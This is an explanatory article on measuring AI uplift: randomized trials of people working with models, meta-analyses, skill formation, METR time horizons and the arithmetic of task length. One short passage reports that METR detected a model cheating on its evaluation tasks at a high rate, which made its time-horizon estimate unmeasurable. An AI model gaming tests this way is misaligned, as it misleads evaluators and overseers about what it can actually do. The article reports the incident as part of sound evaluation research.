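# Why better AI tools may not raise measured human performance

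## What is measured when people work with AI

AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write reports, analyse data and program computers. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments to measure uplift, the difference that access to an AI tool makes to the speed, quality or value of a person's work. Models have improved quickly, but measured uplift has often grown much less, and sometimes not at all. In an experiment on professional tasks in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), the strongest models, working alone, earned average grades above 6 out of 7. People who did the same tasks with a model's help averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had.

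### Three ways of doing the same task

The comparison has three conditions. In "human alone", people do the task without a model. In "AI alone", the model does it and nobody edits the result. In "human with AI", people do it with a model available. Merali's participants averaged 3.52 alone. Those with a model scored about 0.8 of a point higher, but still more than 1.6 points below the best models. Without the AI-alone condition, the experiment would have shown the gain but not the shortfall.

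Uplift is the result of human with AI minus the result of human alone. Some researchers also calculate synergy, which is the result of human with AI minus the better of human alone and AI alone, so it is positive only if the pair beats both. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports both figures for six clinical settings and 8,723 readings, each a single clinician's judgment of a single case. An estimated probability of disease p scores 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so an estimate of 0.7 for a real melanoma scores 0.91 and an estimate of 0.4 scores 0.64. On melanoma, clinicians with AI support scored 0.084 higher than clinicians without it and 0.021 lower than the model alone. That shortfall is close to the smallest that 1,508 readings can detect, but in all six settings the model did best, followed by the assisted clinician and then the clinician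 alone.

The order is different on other tasks. The same paper cites a coding benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) on which an AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89% and people with the agent 31.11%. Any such ranking applies to one model on one set of tasks, and a stronger model can change it. Researchers also cannot always test the AI alone, because the whole task has to be handed over in writing and much office work does not come in that form.

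### Yardsticks

Uplift also depends on what the experimenter measures. Experimenters often measure time, but the results are easy to misread. If a task that took a worker 60 minutes now takes 20, the result can be correctly reported as 67% less time or as three times the speed, which sound quite different. The two figures nearly agree when the savings are small (8% less time is about 9% more speed).

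Some studies measure productivity by counting output. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured the time to finish a task, four counted commits (saved batches of changes to the code) and one counted lines of code. Such counts are easy to get from company records. But a programmer can double the number of commits by splitting one change into two, without producing anything more.

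Measuring quality requires graders, ideally ones who do not know which work was done with AI, and a scale, which has a highest and a lowest score. Pay can combine speed and quality in one number if the experimenter sets the fees well, but the result then depends partly on the fee schedule. In Merali's experiment, access to AI raised the average grade by 18% and total earnings per minute by 146%. Earnings rose partly because people worked faster and partly because a grade of 5 or more doubled the fee.

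Value, meaning how much the work is worth to the person, the team or the employer, is closest to what most people want to know and the hardest to observe. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who gets AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project hardly needed a dashboard. There is reason to distrust these self-reported estimates, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

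Two accurate measures need not move together. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers and found that AI cut working time by 3.8%, but the time people saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output.

### Trials and standard deviations

In most firms, keen and capable workers probably adopt a new tool first, so its users would outperform everyone else even if the tool did nothing. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. Everyone does the same tasks under the same rules, and the experimenter compares the groups' averages. The groups differ at the start only by chance, which matters less as they grow, so the experimenter can attribute any difference too large to be chance to the tool. Some trials randomize tasks instead of people, so that each worker does some tasks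 with AI and some without.

The control group, which works without the AI tool, usually has some other help. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The researchers described control groups with internet search, access to human experts or other software. A gain over a search engine and a gain over a human expert are different quantities, but researchers call both "uplift". The word also suggests improvement, although some trials find that people do worse with AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has also used it for the progress of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no people.

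Trials of AI tools measure performance in different units, such as minutes, marks and dollars. To put the results on one scale, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If five reports get grades of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, their average is 4. Their distances from the average are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and the squares of those distances, 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, average 4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 2 marks. If AI raised the average grade from 4 to 5, the effect would be half a standard deviation. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a typical person from the middle of the unaided group to above roughly 69% of it.

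In Merali's study, grades rose by 18%, which was 0.60 of a point or 0.34 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 1.8 points. The size of a gain in standard deviations depends on how much the participants differed from one another. Among people half as varied, the same 0.60-point gain would be 0.68 standard deviations.

A common unit lets researchers pool experiments in a meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, the largest meta-analysis on this subject, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 effects from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For only 171 of the effects, the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and there people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better separately, the person or the AI. Merali's pattern is therefore not unusual, though experiments that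 include an AI-alone condition may differ from the rest in other ways. Results also vary so much between experiments that neither average reliably predicts the result for a particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that expressing a gain in speed and a gain in accuracy in the same unit does not make them equally valuable.

### Skill without the tool

All of these figures measure what people do while they have the tool. They don't measure unaided skill, which is what a person can do without it. Suppose a pupil gets 12 of 20 long multiplications right with pencil and paper and 19 with a calculator. After a term of using the calculator, the pupil still gets 19 with it and 12 without it. The calculator raised the pupil's performance by seven, but unaided skill did not change. If the pupil's pencil work had got worse over the term, the score without the calculator might have been 10, and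 a teacher who set only calculator tests would not have noticed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates immediate output from learning. Y is the immediate output, such as an essay, code or an answer. K₀ and K₁ are what a person can do without the tool before and after a period of using it, and learning is the difference, ΔK = K₁ − K₀. To measure K₁ properly, researchers have to test people after a delay and on unfamiliar problems, as well as immediately on familiar ones. Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative, and AI companies' usage records contain only Y. Perkins (1993) made the same distinction between effects *with* a technology, which last as long as a person is using it, and effects *of* it, which continue without it.

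Research on real calculators roughly fits the example. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies. In mixed-ability classes, pupils who had learned with calculators scored 0.32 standard deviations higher in computation than other pupils when the test allowed calculators. When it did not, they scored 0.08 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Low-ability pupils did better than the example predicts. They scored 0.51 higher with calculators and 0.30 higher without them, so they kept some of the benefit. High-ability pupils scored 0.31 lower without calculators, but results varied too much between studies for a firm conclusion.

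How well people perform after working with AI may depend on how they used it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave people Connect Four or Othello endgames to play with a chat assistant that already knew the best next move, then similar puzzles to play without it. People who had explained their reasoning to the assistant tended to do better on the later puzzles (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 is no link and 1 a perfect one), while those who had asked it for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These habits were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

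### A tool, or a better tool

The benefit of having an AI tool is easily confused with the benefit of having a better one. Suppose people score 50 without AI, 70 with last year's model and 71 with this year's. A trial comparing this year's model with no AI would correctly find a gain of 21 points, but it would not show that the new model added only one point over the old one.

Merali's results for quality are similar. Access to a model raised grades, but a stronger model did not raise them further. In the experiments in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than without, and they still gained when the model scored below a typical person working alone. A large gain from "AI" is therefore poor evidence of the value of a strong model. Nor does a trial in which a new model adds nothing over an old one show that AI is useless, since both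 may be far better than no AI.

Most experiments have only compared people who have an AI tool with people who don't. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were trials that compared people given access to AI with a control group. That is a small sample, and six of the studies concerned biology, but Vaccaro and colleagues' figure of 0.53 also averages comparisons between people with and without AI. Cost is a large part of the reason, because a trial needs new participants each time, whereas a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model.

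Detecting the added benefit of a better model also takes far more participants than detecting whether AI helps at all. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is about 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.53 requires 57 people per group, or 114 in all, and the median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. If a better model adds a further 0.1, detecting that gain requires 1,600 people per group. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show that AI helps, but it has almost no chance of showing that the newer model helps a little more.

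The alternative is to compare old trials with new ones. Maier and colleagues did this for programming by adding studies to the pool in order of publication from 2022 to 2025. The average effect settled at 0.33 standard deviations while the models improved greatly. This suggests that better models may not increase the effect, but a running average changes slowly because each new study is averaged with all the earlier ones, and the studies also differ in their programmers and tasks.

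The economist Robert Solow described an older form of this puzzle in 1987, when he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists had been arguing over the remark for more than a decade when Triplett (1999) reviewed the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*.

Several mechanisms can make a person's gain smaller than the model's. Short tasks leave little time to save, and scores near the top of a scale can't rise much further. Users override or weaken good output, and some lose skills through lack of practice. People shift time to work that AI has made faster, whether or not that work matters much. Studies lose the people and tasks with the largest gains, and more of the gain can fail to show up in company or national accounts.

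## What happens when people are given a better model

Developers plan AI models around scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's results on technical tests and its training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tenfold more compute has improved results by a predictable amount across six orders of magnitude of model size, but the laws predict technical scores, not value to users. To measure what users gain, an experimenter has to randomly assign models of different strength to people who do the same work. Merali has done this twice, with translators in 2024 and with office professionals in 2025. Better models raised the quality of the translations but not of the office work, although people probably finished the office work a little faster.

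### Consultants, analysts and managers

The 2025 trial had over 500 participants, most from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience in their profession, and a screening survey removed about 90% of applicants. About a third of the tasks went to people without AI. The other participants each used one of 13 models, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), in a text-only chat window.

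The nine tasks, three for each profession, took 26 minutes on average. Some were analytical, such as testing a hypothesis or writing up results. Others had several steps and needed other documents or software. In one of these, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on opening a textile factory in Greece, check its figures against two long documents from the International Monetary Fund, and email the analyst feedback. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if expert graders gave their work at least 5 out of 7.

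Participants took about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released (p ≈ 0.04, where p is the probability of a trend at least this strong if the true trend were zero). The reduction was 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on multi-step tasks, though the multi-step figure was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Merali concludes that multi-step work benefits more slowly from better models, but the data give little support for this, because after adjustment for participants' backgrounds the reductions are 10.5% for analytical tasks and 9.6% for multi-step tasks (still not significant). The plain chat window may also have limited the time saved, since a model that can only return text can't build a chart in a spreadsheet and email it. An agent that did both might save much more time.

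The 8% also includes some of the difference between having AI and not having it. Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the model's release, and gave people without AI a date of zero. This choice can matter a lot. Grades on analytical tasks rise by 0.38 points a year when models are ordered by release date and the no-AI group is set at zero, but among people who had AI, grades don't rise at all with their model's compute. The 8% is also used in a projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years, so the problem affects that projection too.

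A cleaner comparison includes only people who had a model and sorts them by the model's training compute. Tenfold more compute went with about 6% less time, but the estimate is so imprecise (p ≈ 0.31) that the true effect could be anything from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali's public registration, filed in May 2025 before the trial began, lists productivity by compute as the main analysis, and the better-known 8% yearly gain comes from a different one. The paper still uses the compute estimate to divide up that yearly gain. Compute grew about sixfold a year, which would account for a little under 60% of the gain, and the paper credits the rest to better algorithms. That division is fragile because the yearly gain was estimated partly from people without AI, whom the compute estimate leaves out.

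Having any model cut the average time by only about two minutes out of 27, a difference that could be due to chance, yet base pay per minute rose by 81%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. The 81% is relative to a statistically adjusted $0.69 a minute, but people without AI actually averaged $0.98, and relative to that the rise is 50%. The same change of baseline reduces the rise in total earnings per minute from 146% to 71%. Very fast workers probably account for much of the remaining gap. For example, two people who take 10 and 50 minutes on a $15 task average 30 minutes and $0.90 a minute. If AI halves the faster person's time and doesn't help the slower one, average time falls by 8% and average earnings per minute rise by 83%.

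### Grades that did not rise

Merali also gave the analytical tasks directly to 11 models and had experts grade the unedited answers on the same scale. These grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, from about 3.5 for the weakest models to about 6 for the strongest. The grades of people who worked with a model showed no such trend (p ≈ 0.85). They stayed near 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

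People improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong ones worse. With a weak model, the result was better than either the person or the model could produce alone. An average of the two would have fallen between them, so people must have caught some of the model's errors and kept passages better than their own. For example, suppose a report has to get ten points right, and a person rewrites three passages of any draft. A weak draft gets five points right, the rewriting corrects two errors, and the report ends with seven. A strong draft gets nine right, so most of the rewriting falls on passages that were already correct. If it spoils two of them, the report again ends with seven. Merali similarly interprets the results to mean that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they would have written.

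*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working together improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but reduced it by 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding a user does not always make a strong model's results worse, though. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models averaged 0.422 on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, below the 0.605 that the best model averaged alone. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the novices averaged 0.278, above the best model's 0.211.

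### How firm the 2025 result is

Some readers objected that the points on the graphs were noisy and had no error bars, and that outliers might have shaped the trends. The noise is large. The trend for assisted work rests on 167 analytical tasks, or about 13 for each model. Grades had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the average for any one model could easily be off by up to a point. Merali had registered a plan for 16 models and 750 tasks, about 47 per model, done by 250 people in five professions. The published analyses cover 13 models and fewer than 480 tasks, and leave out two of the professions, solicitors and software engineers.

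The slope for people with AI was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.27. The models' own slope was 0.51, well outside that interval, and the difference between the two slopes is about two and a half times its standard error. It is fairly safe to conclude that people's performance improved less than the models' did, but much less safe to conclude that it did not improve at all, because the data are also compatible with it improving half as much.

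Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard of quality, but this doesn't fit the pay scheme well. The bonus began at 5, so someone who wanted the most money for the least effort should have aimed for 5, not 4.35. With one of the strongest models, that person could usually have earned the bonus within minutes by submitting the first answer unedited. Because 4.35 is an average, many people may have reached 5 while many others fell well short. Still, people who missed out on $15 probably either failed to recognize a good answer or never received one. The models working alone had the complete task, whereas participants wrote their own prompts and may have left things out. The trial did not test these explanations against each other.

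### Translators

In the 2024 trial, Merali hired 300 professional translators through Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, 1,800 tasks in all. Each person translated one text without AI, to measure their skill, and then five more, either with one of 13 models or without any. Three experienced translators graded each text. With a model, the average time per text fell from 10 minutes to 7.

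Better models added to the gain. Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 12.3% less time and grades 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) higher. The standard error of the grade increase is 0.03 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because five texts by the same translator are not independent, but the error would have to be about four times as large to put the trend in doubt. Most of the time savings went to translators who had been slower on the first text. They saved 21.1% per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

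| | Translators, 2024 | Office professionals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the compute analysis | 1,391 | 316 (167 analytical) |
| Average time without AI | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average grade without AI | 4.51 | 3.52 (analytical) |
| Grade needed for the bonus | 6 | 5 |
| Time, per tenfold compute | 12.3% less | 6% less (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade, per tenfold compute | 0.25 higher | 0.03 lower (analytical, p ≈ 0.85) |

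The two results on quality may not conflict. A slope of 0.25 points per tenfold increase in compute is just inside the interval for the 2025 trial, although the slope in standard deviations, 0.18, corresponds to about 0.32 points on the 2025 tasks, which is just outside. If the true slope in 2025 had been 0.25 points, a trial of that size would still have failed to detect it about two times in three.

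If the difference is real, the most plausible reason is the type of task. A short translation fits in a chat window, and the translator can compare the result with the original sentence by sentence and keep whatever is right. In an analytical task, the person has to decide which background and questions to give the model, and has no original to check the answer against.

The 2024 trial also used different models, which covered just over two orders of magnitude of compute. The largest was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people stop benefiting from better models once the models are well ahead of them, the translators may not have reached that point. Access to a model raised their average grade by only 0.20, and judging by the slope, those with the smallest models scored about as well as those with none, whereas in 2025 people gained as much from weak models as from strong ones. The translators'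 higher grades also don't show that they passed on all of the models' improvement, because Merali did not report grades for the models' unedited translations, and those may have risen by much more than 0.25.

### When a weak model is almost as useful

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71% and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. People improved by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with the small model, and the margins of error overlap. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

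People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying. The researchers estimate that people with the small model changed a wrong answer to a right one on 25% of the tasks and a right answer to a wrong one on 12.3%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 29% and 8.6%. Being able to converse with the AI seems to matter. In a second dataset, people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply, and they did worse than people without the AI on every question that it got wrong.

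These questions have one right answer, and GPT-4o was only moderately better at them than the participants. The experiment therefore does not cover the conditions in which office professionals made a strong model's work worse. It shows that a model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps people.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed 243 programmers working with seven models of different quality, some through a chat window and others through code autocomplete. Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains in productivity were not proportional to the gains in score. Their preferences among the models did not match their performance, so asking them which model they liked better would not have revealed which one helped them more.

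### Old prompts and a new model

People who get a better model may keep using it like the old one. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an upgrade's benefit depends on users changing their prompts, the written instructions they give a model. In an online experiment with 1,893 people, they randomly assigned some to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and others to its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Participants made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture, and the fifth who came closest received triple pay. A program scored each image's similarity to the target, and people with DALL-E 3 came closer by 0.19 standard deviations.

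The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the gain, the part due to the model alone. The rest appeared only with prompts from people who had used DALL-E 3. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, and the extra words were mostly description. When the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, the images were no better than before, so the added detail helped only with a model that could render it.

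People made this adjustment by trial and error in about 22 minutes, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much skilled and unskilled users gained from it. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, instead of leaving the adjustment to the user. The rewriting often added details or changed the meaning, and it removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit. The experiment covers one upgrade and one kind of task, in which people could see the right result. An office worker who never sees what a perfect answer looks like gets less help from trial and error.

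Jahani and colleagues model the quality of a user's result as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompts. Each unit of effort subtracts k from the user's net benefit. The best choice of effort gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs), which always rises with a better model. Jahani and colleagues state that effort rises too, but the formula implies this only while θs is below about 2.7 times k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, an increase in θ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 3.5 units to 2.6 and raises quality from 0.50 to 0.875. If the user had kept up the old effort, quality would have reached 0.94. Part of the improvement therefore goes to saving effort, which a trial that measured only quality would not measure. This could explain some of the 2025 result, but not all of it, since quality in the formula still rises.

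The formula assumes that users know how good the model is. Qi and Wang (2026) drop that assumption in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their theory, a worker divides limited effort among projects that AI helps complete. A worker who judges the AI correctly produces more as it improves. A worker who overrates it puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a stronger AI lowers total output. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project, so output still rises with a stronger AI, but more slowly.

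Another theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), concerns users who don't know which tasks a new model does well. At first they benefit only from improvements in tasks they already give to the AI. Someone who uses AI only to polish emails gains nothing from a new model's better data analysis until something prompts them to try it. The 2025 trial excluded this kind of loss by setting the tasks and giving everyone practice with the model. In ordinary work, where people choose which tasks to give the AI, the loss could be large.

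Trials like these also go out of date quickly, because developers release new models while researchers are still grading the results. So Merali is setting up ECONbench, a permanent panel of professionals from consulting, law, finance and data analysis who will do a standard set of tasks whenever a major model comes out. Merali does not appear to have published results from the panel by early December 2026. The members will get more practised over time, so the experimenters will have to separate that effect from the effect of better models, for example by keeping some members on an older model. Merali also plans trials with machine-learning and scientific work that takes several days, where a better model could save far more time than on a 26-minute task.

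## Why short tasks leave little room for improvement

Someone who gives a task to an AI tool has to explain what they want and then check the result. If the result is wrong, they may have to do the task by hand after all. On average, an assisted task therefore takes

T = s + c + (1 − p)M

where s is the time to specify the task, c the time to check the result, p the chance that the tool succeeds, and M the time the person needs to do the task by hand. The speedup is M divided by T. If a better model only raises p, it saves very little time on a short task that the old model already did well.

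### Half an hour and a full day

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and specifying and checking take 9 minutes in total. A tool that succeeds 80% of the time reduces the average time to 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 15 minutes. For an eight-hour task, suppose specifying and checking take an hour.

| Time by hand | Specifying and checking | Success rate | Average time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
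| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 80% | 15 minutes | 2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 95% | 10.5 minutes | 2.9 |
| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 100% | 9 minutes | 3.3 |
| 8 hours | 60 minutes | 30% | 396 minutes | 1.2 |
| 8 hours | 60 minutes | 70% | 204 minutes | 2.4 |

On the short task, even a perfect tool can't raise the speedup above 3.3, because the person still spends 9 minutes specifying and checking. Improving the tool from 95% to 100% saves a minute and a half. On the long task, improving it from 30% to 70% saves more than three hours, and a perfect tool would give a speedup of 8.

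The two cases differ in the AI's success rate as well as in length. If success on the 30-minute task had also risen from 30% to 70%, the speedup would have gone from 1.0 to 1.7, which any decent trial could detect. So the argument that short tasks hide progress depends on AI already doing short tasks well and long ones badly.

The equation is also only a rough guide. People can often repair a failed attempt in less time than it would take to start again, and they sometimes miss errors when they check. A person who can predict which tasks the tool will fail on can avoid using it for those and save the time spent specifying them.

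Specifying the task takes up a larger share of the time when the person has information that the model lacks. Epoch AI, a research group, used email to explain why AI had not automated most short tasks by 2025, even though the best models could do hour-long software tasks about half the time. Most emails take much less than an hour, but the model doesn't have details such as the sender's schedule, whether they want the job they have been offered, or what they agreed in last week's conversation. If a reply takes five minutes to write, and explaining all this and checking the draft takes four, even a model that writes perfectly gives a speedup of only 1.25 times.

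### Time horizons

The best-known evidence on how AI success changes with task length is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes alone with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes three seconds (picking out the shell script from four file names), and the longest take more than a day of work. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.

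For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The data determine h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon, while β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

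METR's page of horizon estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually works for less than two hours. Its even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

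The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can score the answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In 2025, for instance, the best systems had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks, but according to Epoch AI they succeeded a little over 40% of the time on simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes.

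The human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Work that takes a contractor two hours may therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. On a task that short, writing instructions for an agent could take most of the time the agent might save. So a model's horizon can grow a lot while the people who know the work best gain little.

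### The latest horizons

With METR's later estimates, we can put real success rates into the time equation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that compiles METR's data, lists models' 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 50% and 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, these horizons were about 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, they were about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours.

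The curves through these points give Opus 4.5 a success rate of about 85% on 30-minute tasks and 41% on eight-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview about 95% and 65%. With the same specifying and checking times, the speedup rises by about a quarter on the half-hour task, from 2.2 to 2.8, and by half on the eight-hour task, from 1.4 to 2.1. The smaller gain on the short task fits the argument, but that task still shows a good part of the improvement.

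The errors in these estimates are large. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, mainly because METR had too few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. After expanding the suite in January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest.

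METR (2026) also detected cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

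*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

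The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

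Equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that does well on three-minute software tasks should therefore do nearly as well on half-hour ones, and performance across the whole range should level off at about the same time. Most tasks in trials of AI assistance are in that range, including Merali's translations and office tasks, although these are not software tasks and may behave differently.

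### Errors over many steps

Success might fall with length partly because a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability q, and a single error ruins the result. It then completes n steps with probability qⁿ. Setting qⁿ equal to 0.5 shows that it completes n = ln 0.5 / ln q steps half the time.

If q rises from 99% to 99.9%, success on a ten-step task rises from 90% to 99%, and the length of task that the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. At three minutes of human work per step, the half-hour task has ten steps, and its speedup rises from 2.5 to 3.2. The eight-hour task has 160 steps. Success on it rises from 20% to 85%, and its speedup from 1.1 to 3.7. The same improvement in the model therefore raises the speedup by about 28% on the short task and more than triples it on the long one.

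*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. To test how well models carry out long chains of steps, the researchers gave them a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. The models then received words one at a time and had to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error.

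Larger models got further into the task than small ones, even though their scores on the first step were nearly the same. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. When the researchers put false totals into a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

The researchers also measured how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of single steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%. On a list of ten numbers, these two models would score 99.9% and 98.2%, so a short test would barely distinguish them, even though GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long.

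Adding up numbers is very different from office work, as the researchers acknowledge. A real task may allow several correct routes, and an agent can often notice an error and fix it. METR's data also don't quite fit a chain of equally difficult steps. In such a chain, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), whatever q is. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times as long, and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 10 times as long. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than the formula implies, so the contrast between short and long tasks is weaker than in the 160-step example.

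### Crashing waves and rising tides

If success barely fell with task length, short tasks would reveal almost as much about a better model as long ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in ordinary text-based work, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, wrote specific examples of each and had 41 models answer them. Workers experienced in the job gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

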